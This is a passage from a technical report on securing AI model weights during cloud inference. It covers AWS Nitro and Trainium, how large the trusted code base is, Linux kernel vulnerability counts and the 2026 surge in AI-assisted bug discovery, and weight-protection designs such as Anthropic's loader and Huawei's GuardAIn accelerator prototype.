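AWS encrypts the memory of all instances with recent processors, starting with Graviton2 (its own server processor) and the equivalent AMD and Intel generations. AWS's *Confidential computing* presents this encryption as an extra defence against physical attacks on the memory. The encryption doesn't stop the hypervisor from reading the data, because the processor decrypts it for software that has permission to read it. Only instances with SEV-SNP turned on have their own memory key.

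| Event | Ordinary Nitro instance | Confidential virtual machine and confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|
| AWS employee misuses an administrative account | No command reads the weights | Host can't read the weights |
| Co-tenant exploits a bug in the hypervisor | Weights exposed | Weights protected |
| AWS installs a malicious hypervisor | Weights exposed | Weights protected, unless AWS also forges attestation |
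| Outsider exploits the serving process | Weights exposed | Weights exposed |

The second column assumes that Nitro works as AWS describes, and the third assumes that the processor and GPU work as described. SEV-SNP alone isn't enough for an accelerator instance, because the accelerator also needs a confidential mode. AWS's overview lists SEV-SNP but no confidential mode for GPUs or Trainium chips.

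### Nitro Enclaves

A customer may also want to protect weights from its own administrators. AWSInsider (2024) reported that one of AWS's goals for AI was to let customers load weights into hardware where their own users and software can't read them.

Nitro Enclaves, introduced in 2020, do this for work on the main processor. The hypervisor takes some cores and memory from a customer's virtual machine, the parent, and uses them to run a second, isolated virtual machine, the enclave. Even the parent's administrator can't log in to the enclave. It has no network connection or permanent storage, and communicates with the parent over a local channel.

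An enclave can use a document signed by AWS to prove which software it contains. The open-source emulator QEMU can imitate an enclave on other machines, but it can't provide attestation backed by valid AWS certificates, according to QEMU's *AWS Nitro Enclaves*.

Enclaves appear unable to use an accelerator. AWS describes how to assign them cores and memory but describes no way to assign them a GPU or Trainium chip. An enclave could receive the key to the weights and decrypt them, but it would then have to pass the plaintext to the parent, which has the accelerator. An administrator of the parent could then copy the weights. Enclaves are still useful for small secrets, such as a key that signs requests, and for models small enough to run on a CPU.

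### Releasing the key to a whole instance

For large models, the better tool is instance attestation, which AWS added in 2025. It relies on NitroTPM, a virtual security chip that records measurements as an instance boots:

1. The model owner builds a machine image that contains the operating system, accelerator driver and serving software, and calculates its expected measurements. AWS calls such images Attestable AMIs.
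2. The owner writes a policy for the weights' key that requires those measurements.
3. The instance boots from the image, and NitroTPM records the actual measurements.
4. The instance creates a temporary key pair and requests a signed attestation document that contains the measurements and the public key.
5. AWS's key management service checks the document against the policy. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key.
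6. The instance decrypts the weights' key, decrypts the weights and loads them onto the accelerator.

If the owner builds the image without any login, the company's own administrators can't easily get in either. The measurements can also cover the accelerator's kernel driver, which an Nvidia GPU's attestation report leaves out. Like other boot measurements, they won't reveal a break-in that happens after boot.

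An administrator who can edit the key's policy can defeat the procedure by removing the required measurements, as in the scenario from Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The owner should give control of the policy to people who don't run the instances.

AWS signs the attestation document, runs the hypervisor that the customer has to trust, and normally operates the service that checks the document and releases the key. The owner can remove the last of these dependencies by using an outside key service to verify the document.

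### The Nitro Isolation Engine

A bug in the hypervisor could expose the weights, so AWS has tried to prove that the hypervisor's most sensitive part has no bugs. Mulligan (2025) announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a new component that enforces the separation between virtual machines. The rest of the Nitro Hypervisor still controls which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it no longer has direct access to their memory. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting on it.

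AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust and proved theorems about it with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. The models and proofs total about 330,000 lines. The proofs show that the verified operations do what their specifications require, always finish, and contain no memory-safety or other run-time errors. They also show that one virtual machine's private data stays hidden from other virtual machines and can't be changed by them.

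To make "hidden" precise, Amazon Science uses a property called noninterference. Let s and t be two states of the machine, and let s ~ t mean that an observer can't tell them apart. Then every step must satisfy:

if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t)

Suppose two machines each have a public register containing 0, but one has a private register containing 0 and the other a private register containing 1. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. If both then run a program that sets the public register to 1 when the private register contains 1, the public registers will differ and the observer will learn the private value. The proof rules out such steps, except for specific disclosures that the design permits. For an inference node, this means that two servers that differ only in the weights inside one virtual machine should look the same from another virtual machine.

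#### What the proof leaves out

Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof assumes, among other things, a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. The proofs of seL4, an earlier verified operating system kernel, extend to the binary code, so they rely less on the compiler. A flaw in the processor could break either system.

Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who did the verification, say it covers power management, the main operations for managing virtual machines and part of memory-fault handling. They plan to add PCI device management. Until then, the proof omits code that is particularly important for accelerators, which are PCI devices with direct access to memory.

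Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Amazon Science claims only that it is the first in a commercial cloud. That claim is easier to defend because Columbia Engineering's *SeKVM* describes an earlier academic system with proofs about the security of virtual machines. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs.

#### Whether it protects accelerator instances

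The engine runs on all instances with AWS's Graviton5 processor, starting with the M9g and M9gd types, which have no accelerators. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, AWS added six Graviton5 types in December 2026 for work such as storage, networking and chip design.

Trainium servers seem to use other processors. 3DTested lists Intel's Xeon for Trainium2 and the first type of Trainium3 system, and a Graviton of unspecified generation for the second type. That Graviton presumably predates Graviton5, because AWS launched the second type before the M9g, its first Graviton5 instance. AWS's largest Nvidia systems use Nvidia's own processors. The engine therefore doesn't appear to protect any current accelerator instance, although AWS could extend it to future Trainium servers.

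### Trainium's software

AWS's software for Trainium, called Neuron, has the same main layers as CUDA and ROCm. The table shows how AWS has generally distributed each layer, though this can change between releases.

| Layer | Where it runs | Form | What a flaw or backdoor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Guest kernel | Source code, compiled on the customer's machine | Map one process's device memory into another |
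| Runtime library | Serving process | Compiled | Copy the weights while loading them |
| Graph compiler | Build machine or inference node | Compiled | Insert instructions that leak weights |
| Device firmware | Trainium chip | No source code known to be public | Read device memory |

A framework such as PyTorch or vLLM passes the model to the compiler, which produces a program file for the chip. The runtime loads this file and the weights through the kernel driver. Operators often cache compiled files to save time. Anyone who can write to the cache could substitute a malicious program, so the cache needs the same protection as the serving software.

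According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*, customers can also write their own chip programs through the Neuron Kernel Interface, which gives them direct access to Trainium's instructions. Because these programs don't have to come from AWS's main compiler, AWS can't rely on that compiler to reject dangerous instructions, so the driver and the chip have to enforce isolation between processes.

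Neuron changes often. AWS's documentation lists ten releases from 2.25 to 2.34, plus six smaller updates. It also includes a guide to producing core dumps, which record a system's state for debugging. A dump that includes device memory could contain weights, so an operator should turn dumps off in production or protect the files as carefully as it protects the model.

AWS announces flaws in its software through security bulletins, which customers should check for the versions they run. A short list of flaws would be weak evidence that Neuron is safe, because the fuzzing studies that found bugs in Nvidia's and AMD's drivers didn't test Neuron's, and no one has published an examination of Trainium comparable to IBM and Ohio State's detailed examination of the H100.

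#### Weights spread across a rack

The larger Trainium3 system connects 36 servers of four chips each, 144 chips in total, through switches that AWS calls NeuronSwitch. Each chip has 144 GB of device memory, so one server has 576 GB. A trillion-parameter model would need at least two servers at 8 bits per parameter but would fit on one at 4 bits.

AWS's 2024 goals included encrypting every externally accessible link between accelerators. Weights may cross these links during loading, so a model owner should ask whether the chosen accelerator generation encrypts all of them.

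In December 2026, AWS introduced Trainium3SR, a chip that keeps weights in on-chip memory instead of HBM. An ordinary Trainium3 processes the user's prompt, and the new chip then generates the answer. On-chip memory is harder to tap than HBM and isn't vulnerable to Rowhammer, which affects DRAM. But both chips need the model's weights, so the system has to protect two copies.

### Trainium compared with Nvidia GPUs on AWS

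AWS's Nvidia servers also run on Nitro; SiliconANGLE (2025) reported this for the GB300 systems. The layers below the customer's virtual machine are therefore similar to those on Trainium servers, but using Nvidia's accelerators means also trusting Nvidia.

| | Trainium instance | Nvidia instance |
|---|---|---|
| Server management and hypervisor | AWS | AWS |
| Main processor | Intel or AWS | Intel, AMD or Nvidia |
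| Accelerator and its firmware | AWS | Nvidia |
| Kernel driver and runtime library | AWS | Nvidia |
| Outside research on the accelerator's software | Little | Several detailed studies |

A model owner who uses AWS has to trust AWS whether the model runs on Nvidia GPUs or Trainium. Choosing Trainium removes Nvidia's closed firmware and CUDA from the trusted base, along with the risk that someone steals Nvidia's signing keys. It doesn't necessarily leave less code to trust, since Trainium needs its own firmware and the Neuron software.

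AWS both makes Trainium's firmware and runs the network, as Google does with its TPUs. Trainium is the simpler choice for a model owner worried mainly about flaws at a second supplier, but an owner worried about AWS itself would do better with a cloud that offers Nvidia's confidential mode, because Nitro's guarantees depend on AWS.

Many customers will choose chips based on price and availability. *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*, in The Decoder, reported that Anthropic already uses large Trainium clusters. AWS also plans to install another two million Nvidia GPUs over two years, according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*. The difference in trusted firmware between Trainium and Nvidia systems may also fade with Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, which will support Nvidia's NVLink Fusion so that the two companies' chips can work together directly. If a customer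 connects them this way, Nvidia's firmware could return to the trusted base of a Trainium system.

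## How large the trusted base is, in code and in vulnerabilities

When a model owner has to trust more code, people can check less of it. The Linux kernel is the largest layer that outsiders can measure on all four platforms. It normally runs the virtual machine that holds the plaintext weights, and often the host too.

### Lines of code and megabytes

The Linux kernel's source tree had 41,605,120 lines just before the first test release of Linux 7.4 on 1 November 2026, according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits*. Phoronix used the program cloc to exclude comments and blank lines, which left 31,417,938 lines of code. That was about 456,000 more than in Linux 7.3, released two weeks earlier, and the increase alone is twelve times the size of Caliptra's core firmware.

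For the first test release of Linux 7.2, OSTechNix reports 43.18 million lines with a plain line counter and 42.58 million with tokei, which works much like cloc. Techzine gives 40.42 million for 7.2, based on Phoronix's figures. The 7 percent difference between the highest and lowest of these totals hardly matters for security. IlSoftware.it's *Linux 7.2 supera 43 milioni di righe* cites a cloc count of 43.9 million for the same version. This is probably a mistake, because SoylentNews reports a cloc count of 39.9 million for 7.1, and cloc gives 41.0 million for 7.3.

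The tree supports many kinds of processor and thousands of devices, and each inference node loads only the parts it needs.

AMD's GPU driver is the largest driver in the Linux kernel, mainly because of generated files. In the first test release of Linux 7.0, its directory had 6,048,151 lines, according to Root.cz's *AMDGPU s AMDKFD přesahují 6 miliónů řádků zdrojového kódu*. About 4.4 million of them were in header files that a program generates for each GPU. These files list the addresses of hardware registers and the meaning of their bits, and contain almost no logic. Without them, the driver has about 1.6 million lines, 27 percent of the total.

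ETN's *Linux-ydin paisuu yli 41 miljoonaan riviin* puts AMD's graphics code at about 16 percent of the kernel source in the first test release of Linux 7.3, or roughly 6.6 million lines. The register headers in that code keep growing. Larabel (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements*, quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, as saying that AMD register definitions made up a third of the changes in 7.4. Much of the driver code outside the headers operates displays, which AMD's Instinct accelerators don't have.

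The available figure for Nvidia's open modules is their compiled size. The technical blog threedots.ovh lists two precompiled parts of the open driver, a 6.3 MB part for controlling the GPU and a 1.8 MB part for displays. The main part of the closed driver is 44 MB, but it also contains firmware for several of the GPU's processors, so the difference doesn't measure how much code Nvidia has moved to the GSP. The open modules matter more for current inference nodes because Nvidia supports Blackwell and later GPUs only with these modules, and confidential computing also requires them.

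These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Zou and colleagues, who put Nvidia's driver at about five times the size of AMD's. Their count may leave out much of AMD's driver, such as its display code.

Sizes are even less informative for firmware, because nobody can reliably convert megabytes into lines of code. Nvidia's GSP files for driver 580.142 take up about 106 MB. When Nvidia first contributed its GSP images to Linux's shared firmware collection, Phoronix put the collection's AMD folder, which covered about a decade of GPUs, at 80 MB.

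Hypervisor code is difficult to count separately. KVM, the most common open-source hypervisor, is part of the Linux kernel, so the kernel's total includes it. A KVM host also needs a program such as QEMU to emulate the virtual machine's other hardware, which adds code. AWS has not published the size of the Nitro Hypervisor. It distributes the source code of Trainium's Neuron driver but doesn't appear to publish a line count.

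### The four platforms side by side

Each entry gives the layer's size, whether its source is public, and who can change it. "Image builder" means whoever builds the operating system image for the inference node. As in the earlier table of signers, the firmware entries for AMD, Google and AWS assume that the chip's designer signs its firmware.

| Layer | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU | AWS Trainium |
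|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator firmware | 106 MB for all supported GPUs; closed; Nvidia | 80 MB for a decade of GPUs; closed; AMD | Unknown; closed; Google | Unknown; no public source known; AWS |
| Kernel driver | 8.1 MB compiled, without the module for memory shared by CPU and GPU; open; image builder | 1.6 million lines without generated headers; open; image builder | Unknown; open where it is Linux's VFIO; image builder | Unknown; open; image builder |
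| Runtime library | Unknown; closed; Nvidia | Unknown; open; AMD or image builder | Unknown; closed; Google | Unknown; closed; AWS |
| Kernel under the serving process | 31.4 million lines of code; open; image builder | Same | Same on rented machines; unknown on Google's own | Same |
| Hypervisor | Part of the kernel if KVM, otherwise unknown; open or closed; cloud provider | Same | Unknown; closed; Google | Unknown; closed; AWS |
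| Host and BMC firmware | Unknown; mostly closed; server maker | Same | Unknown; closed; Google | Unknown; closed; AWS |

The Google and AWS columns have the most unknowns because these companies keep more of their code private, and that code could be small or large. AWS's hypervisor, for instance, leaves out much of what an ordinary host runs. AMD has the largest measurable driver partly because it publishes code for work that Nvidia does inside closed firmware.

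### Vulnerability records from 2024 to 2026

A CVE number identifies a publicly known security flaw. The Linux project began issuing CVE numbers for its kernel in 2024. It was the third-largest issuer that year and the largest in 2025, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*.

| Period | Kernel CVEs | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,069 | Flaws that developers fixed that year |
| 2025 | 2,421 | Flaws that developers fixed that year, as counted after the 10,000th number |
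| First half of 2026 | 2,308 | CVEs listed under Linux |

The first two figures come from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases and posts as gregkh. The third is also his, and Linuxiac reported it in *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026).

The Linux kernel project doesn't rate the severity of its flaws, so there is no official figure for the share that are high or critical. According to *What is the Linux CNA?*, a page by the grading site RadicalNotion.AI, none of the kernel's 10,294 vulnerability records carried a severity score from the project. Other organisations add scores later.

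Nvidia, AMD and AWS publish bulletins for individual products or problems, but none appears to publish a yearly total of vulnerabilities in its accelerator software, or the share it rates high or critical. Kroah-Hartman's ranking of vendors by CVE count gives an upper limit for the first half of 2026. Apple came tenth with 284 CVEs and none of the three was in the top ten, so each had at most 284 under its own name, across all its products.

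Google came second with 1,752, but Chrome accounted for 1,584 of these and Android for 153, leaving about 15 for everything else Google makes. That low number is weak evidence about TPU servers, because Google can fix its own machines without telling anyone. Customers don't need a bulletin when they have nothing to install. The same is true of most of AWS's Nitro System.

Kroah-Hartman argues that vendors such as Apple and Microsoft report only flaws they consider serious, while open-source projects often have to report everything because they can't know how others use their code. Slides hosted by LWN explain that the kernel team errs on the side of assigning a CVE number because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and developers often can't tell whether a bug is exploitable when they fix it. Differences in vulnerability counts can therefore reflect how completely each vendor or project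 reports its flaws.

### How many kernel flaws matter

In July 2026 the kernel project published 432 CVEs in two days, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026). Alsawaf (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, tried to find out how many of that month's flaws needed urgent attention. He works on the kernel at the Linux vendor CIQ, and he used several of Anthropic's Claude models to sort the 481 CVEs published since 1 July:

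1. A cheap model read the descriptions and set aside 214, leaving 267.
2. A model read the code of each fix and set aside another 204, leaving 63.
3. A stronger model studied whether an attacker could exploit the flaws and dropped 36, leaving 27.
4. The stronger model then tried to refute each remaining finding.

Alsawaf's final list of serious flaws contained nine, or 1.9 percent of the CVEs examined. Four were reachable without an unusual build option, though each needed particular hardware or settings. The other five affected only machines that used a particular service or feature. The work cost about $192, or 40 cents per CVE. It produced some mistakes, and later stages overturned two earlier judgments that a flaw could help a local user gain more privileges.

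The share would be different on an inference node. Alsawaf's models set aside a flaw in AMD's compute driver partly because an attacker would need an AMD GPU and local access, but an AMD inference node has the GPU, and a co-tenant in a container has local access. The models also set aside several other flaws because developers had already fixed them, including a memory error in KVM that might let an attacker gain privileges. Those fixes don't protect an operator who still runs the old kernel.

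The five flaws that depended on a particular service or feature mostly involved file sharing and network storage, which an inference node can do without. One of the other four was more relevant because it could let a malicious confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor take over the host, which would expose the weights of any ordinary virtual machine on the same server.

### An estimate of undiscovered flaws

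Latent flaws are those that nobody has reported. A simple estimate multiplies three quantities for each layer and adds up the results:

latent flaws = Σ (lines × flaws per line × reachable share)

The reachable share is the fraction of flaws that an attacker could trigger and use to access the weights. Nobody has measured it for an inference node.

The density of flaws is also uncertain, but the kernel's records are a starting point. The project had assigned 9,746 CVE numbers to fixes made between 2019 and 2025, or about one flaw per 3,000 lines in a kernel of about 30 million lines. These flaws are already fixed, so using the same density for the ones that remain is a guess.

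The example below is for a node with AMD GPUs, where the sizes of two layers are known. It assumes 0.1, 0.3 or 1 flaw per thousand lines. It also assumes that the reachable share is 0.5, 2 or 5 percent for the kernel, and 5, 20 or 50 percent for the driver and firmware, which every program on the GPU depends on. The firmware's size is also an assumption.

| Layer | Lines | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
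| Kernel without AMD's driver | 25 million | 13 | 150 | 1,250 |
| AMD's driver without generated headers | 1.6 million | 8 | 96 | 800 |
| Accelerator firmware | 200,000, 500,000 or 1 million | 1 | 30 | 500 |
| Total | | 22 | 276 | 2,550 |

The estimated number of flaws varies by a factor of more than 100, and it leaves out the runtime library, the serving process, any hypervisor code outside the kernel, and the host's firmware. It is too uncertain to use as a forecast. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and even the low estimate is well above zero.

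The example is more useful for comparing layers. In the middle column, AMD's driver makes up 6 percent of the code but contributes 35 percent of the flaws. Counting the generated headers as ordinary code would have made the driver's contribution nearly four times as large and the result meaningless.

Outsiders would have to guess most of the code sizes for a TPU or Trainium server. For an Nvidia server, they can count the lines in the open modules but not in CUDA or the GSP's firmware.

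### An estimate of known flaws still open

Attackers can also use flaws that a vendor has already fixed but an operator hasn't yet patched. If serious flaws become public at a steady rate, the average number open at any time is:

open flaws = flaws per year × patching delay in years

With 24 serious flaws a year and 30 days to patch each one, an average of about two (24 × 30/365) are unpatched at any time. The table shows how this average changes with other values.

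| Serious flaws per year | Patched in 3 days | Patched in 30 days | Patched in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 8 | 49 |

The number of open flaws varies around its average of two. If flaws became public at random times, the operator would have none open about 14 percent of the time (e⁻²). In practice they often become public in batches, which makes the number vary more, but a single kernel update can then fix many of them at once.

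If Alsawaf's share of 1.9 percent applies, a rough estimate is that 45 of the kernel CVEs for 2025 were serious, with about four open at any time under a 30-day delay. At the pace of the first half of 2026, there would be 86 a year, with about seven open at any time. Drivers, firmware and management controllers would add to these totals, but many of the kernel flaws would not apply to a particular node.

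Operators have more control over how long fixes wait to be installed than over the number of flaws. SC Media reports that Jan Schaumann, chief information security architect at the network company Akamai, suggested updating a whole fleet every week. A new fix would then wait 3.5 days on average, so with 24 flaws a year, an average of 0.2 would be open at any given time. Schaumann acknowledged that long testing procedures and contracts make this difficult for large organisations. Choosing only the fixes that look important is a poor shortcut, since picking individual patches can leave a system less secure, as Kroah-Hartman warns in slides hosted by LWN.

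The formula also starts counting only when a flaw becomes public. Kroah-Hartman's *LLMs and the kernel security process* gives the average time from disclosure to exploitation as 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026. The negative figure means that attackers exploited flaws an average of a week before disclosure. His slides don't name the source, and such averages normally cover only flaws that somebody exploited. For those flaws, an operator who patches 30 days after disclosure would be exposed for about 37 days.

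### Flaws that AI systems found in 2026

AI tools changed the rate of vulnerability discovery during 2026. In a March interview, which Miravi reposted as *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*, Kroah-Hartman said that AI-generated security reports had been obviously wrong or low in quality some months earlier, but that AI-driven security work had "really jumped" over the previous month. In *Linux kernel CVEs hit a record pace in May*, Spengler (2026) counted 177 kernel CVEs in March, 378 in April and 892 in May, which was not quite over.

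Linux kernel releases in the 6.x series fixed an average of about 500 CVEs each. The number passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0, reached 1,500 with 7.2 and was nearing 2,000 by September, according to *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026). Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, joked that "some random tools got a bit better in finding bugs". The counts cover flaws fixed during a release cycle, many of which had been in the kernel for years, so the rise doesn't show that new releases are worse.

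Some of the flaws were in GPU drivers. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) lists four in Intel's i915 driver that AI-assisted source code analysis found and Intel's security staff confirmed. For accelerators used in inference, the clearest case is still the 11 bugs that Zou and colleagues found in Nvidia's open modules with a language model's help.

There is less public evidence that AI can discover flaws in hypervisors. Alsawaf's models examined KVM flaws that already had CVE numbers, so his work is evidence only that AI can sort known flaws.

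TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including the kernel. Kroah-Hartman's slides describe an unnamed person's test on 200 targets. It took three days, cost $10,000 and produced 108 verified critical findings, or about $93 per finding. He doesn't identify the targets or explain how the findings were verified, so the test shows only that such searches may be cheap.

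Kroah-Hartman also says that the best models are still wrong a quarter of the time. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) reports that the kernel's revised guide for reporting security bugs advises readers to doubt any AI-assisted report without a working demonstration. The guide also says that several researchers using AI tend to find the same bug at once, often on the same day. Developers therefore fix these bugs in public and withhold only the exploit details. Attackers with similar tools could presumably find the same flaws, so each fix needs to reach inference nodes quickly.

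Maintainers have struggled with the volume. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, said his team was "completely overwhelmed", as Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* reports. He estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches his team had accepted for the next release were low-priority work driven by AI. But by November, AI-written fixes were arriving faster than AI bug reports in BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026). Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point.

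### What faster discovery does to the estimates

Before 2026, past discovery rates offered another way to estimate latent flaws. If flaws enter and leave the kernel at the same steady rate, the number waiting to be found equals that rate multiplied by the average time a flaw survives. Qu (2026) found that kernel bugs last 0.88 years on average when their own author fixes them, which happens in 29.7 percent of cases, and 2.59 years when somebody else does. The overall average is therefore:

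0.297 × 0.88 + 0.703 × 2.59 ≈ 2.1 years

Combined with the 2,421 flaws fixed in 2025, this gives about 5,000 unfixed flaws in the whole kernel, or roughly 0.17 per thousand lines, which is within the range used in the estimate for the AMD node. But Qu's averages include only bugs that somebody eventually found, so they leave out those that have survived longest. Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* links to a report of a 16-year-old flaw that lets an attacker escape from a virtual machine.

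The calculation becomes unreliable when the tools for finding flaws improve. At 2,000 fixes per nine-week release, the kernel would get about 11,600 fixes a year. The same formula would then give 24,000 unfixed flaws, although the kernel does not have five times as many flaws as before. The estimate is too high because it multiplies the new rate by the old lifetime, and better tools have shortened the time a flaw survives.

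How long the surge lasts will be more informative. Suppose there were 5,000 undiscovered flaws and developers add 2,400 a year. At 11,600 discoveries a year, the backlog would shrink by 9,200 a year and run out in about six and a half months. If the high rate continues well beyond that, either the backlog was much larger than past rates suggested, or developers are adding flaws faster than before. They are changing more code. Commits in the main period for new work rose from 13,963 for Linux 7.1 to 19,671 for 7.4, according to Phoronix.

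The surge in disclosures first leaves operators with more known flaws to patch. If serious disclosures rise from 24 to 96 a year, an operator has to cut its patching delay from 30 days to 7.5 to keep an average of two known flaws unpatched. Once a node is up to date, it has fewer undiscovered flaws for attackers to find.

This benefit may not extend to closed-source layers. Most of the 2026 evidence comes from code that anyone can read. Nvidia, AMD, Google and AWS can run similar tools on their own firmware, but outsiders can't see how many flaws those tools find.

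## Designs that make the trusted base smaller

A model owner can reduce the amount of code that handles plaintext weights, as well as patching faster. Anthropic has proposed moving decryption into one small program, and Huawei researchers have moved it into the accelerator. RAND has instead designed a data centre that limits what compromised accelerators can send out.

### Anthropic's loader and invoker

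On an ordinary inference server, the process that holds the weights also parses requests, schedules them and handles network traffic, and a flaw in any of this code can expose the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes splitting this process. A small program, the "model loader and invoker", decrypts the weights, sends them to the accelerator, runs calculations there and returns encrypted results. The rest of the server handles only ciphertext, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk.

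The loader runs in its own virtual machine and appears to the rest of the server as a "virtual accelerator". It does not depend on a model's architecture, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect one loader to work for many models and rarely need changes. Reviewers could then spend much more time on each version.

An intruder in the untrusted part of the server might send the loader an accelerator program that copies weights into an answer. To prevent this, the loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, and the build system requires several engineers to review the code first. But signing doesn't control how someone combines the programs. An intruder could run a reviewed program that copies one buffer to another, with the weights as the source and the answer as the destination. The loader would also have to check for this, and Anthropic doesn't say how it does so.

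Request handling, scheduling and most of the serving framework no longer need to be trusted, but the loader, its operating system, the accelerator's driver and the firmware still do. The hypervisor must also be trusted, because in 2025 there was no well-established way to share a virtual machine's encrypted memory with an accelerator. Anthropic said it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the buildings.

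The build system and the key server become more important. The key server releases the weights' key only to an approved loader. If researchers find a flaw in a loader, the owner must withdraw that version's access to the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load weights.

Anthropic has not said how large the loader is or how it affects speed. In June 2025, it said the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict which features would result. It was also considering having the loader limit outgoing data, or refuse to run the model without a signature from a safety classifier.

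### Native and bridged designs

Pattern Labs, which now calls itself Irregular, and Anthropic describe two ways to include an accelerator in a protected system. In a native design, the accelerator has its own protected environment and can decrypt data itself. In a bridged design it can't, so the system attaches it to a protected environment on the server's processor. Each has two variants:

| Design | Where plaintext weights exist outside the accelerator | What must be trusted on the host |
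|---|---|---|
| Native, accelerator only | Nowhere | Nothing |
| Native, with a protected processor environment | In that environment | The processor's isolation and the software inside the environment |
| Bridged, with access reserved for a protected environment | In that environment and on the bus | The same, plus the hardware or hypervisor that reserves access |
| Bridged, with a whole virtual machine as the environment | In the virtual machine and on the bus | The guest operating system, its services and whatever isolates the virtual machine |

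All four designs depend on the accelerator and its firmware. Nvidia's confidential mode is built into the accelerator but also needs a confidential virtual machine on the host's processor. If the accelerator can obtain the decryption key itself, the host only forwards ciphertext and needs no protected environment.

A bridged system can reserve the accelerator, for example by allowing only certain processor cores to run code that accesses it. But the weights still cross the bus unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach "is not airtight".

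The driver matters more in a bridged design because software on the host has to turn on the accelerator's protections. If that software leaves debugging or performance counters on, an attacker might use them to learn what is in device memory. A flaw in the driver or firmware might let someone load another accelerator program that reads the weights. If the accelerator can't attest to its firmware, the key server has no evidence of what the chip is running.

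Anthropic's loader uses a bridged design, so it can be used with accelerators that have no confidential mode. Anthropic says a root of trust attached to the accelerator would allow a much smaller trusted base.

### A Huawei accelerator that doesn't trust its host

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) proposed a native design that needs no protected environment on the host. The researchers, from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich, later renamed it GuardAIn. *GUARDAIN*, their paper for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes a working prototype on Huawei's Ascend 910A. The prototype changes the chip's firmware and host software but not its hardware, and adds about 2,000 lines of code.

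The Ascend 910A has 32 cores for neural network arithmetic and four general-purpose cores for other tasks. A separate control processor runs the firmware and manages memory. The prototype works as follows:

1. The model owner and the user each agree on a secret key with the chip, which sends them a signed measurement of its firmware.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and the programs that compute the model's layers. The host copies them into device memory and puts the tasks in a queue.
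3. The host tells the chip to run the model. Before decrypting anything, the chip cuts off the host's access to the model, the user's data, the working memory and the queue.
4. The chip checks that the queue contains the right programs in the right order.
5. The general-purpose cores decrypt the weights and the user's data.
6. The chip runs the model and encrypts the answer with the user's key.
7. The chip erases the user's input and lets the host fetch the encrypted answer. The weights stay locked for the next request.

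Step 4 is necessary because the host still writes the queue. It could add a task that copies weights into the answer, which a dishonest user could then decrypt. The check uses message authentication codes (MACs), which are short tags that only someone with the right key can compute. For programs B₁, B₂ and B₃, the owner computes a tag for each and then one for the whole sequence:

mᵢ = MAC(owner's key, Bᵢ)

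m = MAC(owner's key, m₁ ‖ m₂ ‖ m₃)

The symbol ‖ means joining the tags end to end. The host tells the user the addresses where the programs start, and the user computes two more tags:

P₁ = MAC(user's key, start addresses)

P₂ = MAC(user's key, m)

The chip has both keys, so it can recompute all the tags. If the host adds a copying task after the user has approved the addresses, P₁ no longer matches. If the host adds the task earlier, P₁ matches but the sequence of programs doesn't match P₂. In both cases the chip stops. A separate rule prevents the host from placing the output at an address that the weights already occupy.

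#### Measured cost

| Model | Input length in tokens | Extra time per inference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 50 | 16.03% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 500 | 5.34% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 2,000 | 0.91% |
| Llama3-ChatQA-1.5, 8 billion parameters | 2,048 | 0.028% |

Dhar and colleagues also tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, other versions of Llama 3, and CodeLlama. The Llama models generally took less than 0.1 percent longer. The extra time is a smaller share for long inputs because encryption time grows in proportion to input length, while the model's computation grows faster. All these tests ran one request at a time.

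Loading a model takes longer because the chip has to decrypt all the weights. GPT-Neo took 50 to 71 percent longer to load, though this was only about 0.17 seconds. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, changing the host's access to memory took about 7 seconds with 4 KB pages. Pages of 1 GB took about 15 microseconds each, which would cut the total for this model to well under a millisecond.

#### What the prototype still trusts

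The host's firmware, hypervisor, operating system, kernel driver and runtime library no longer need to be trusted. Nor does the processor vendor's isolation technology, which Nvidia's confidential mode needs. An attacker who used a method like TEE.fail to steal secrets from the server's main memory would get only encrypted weights.

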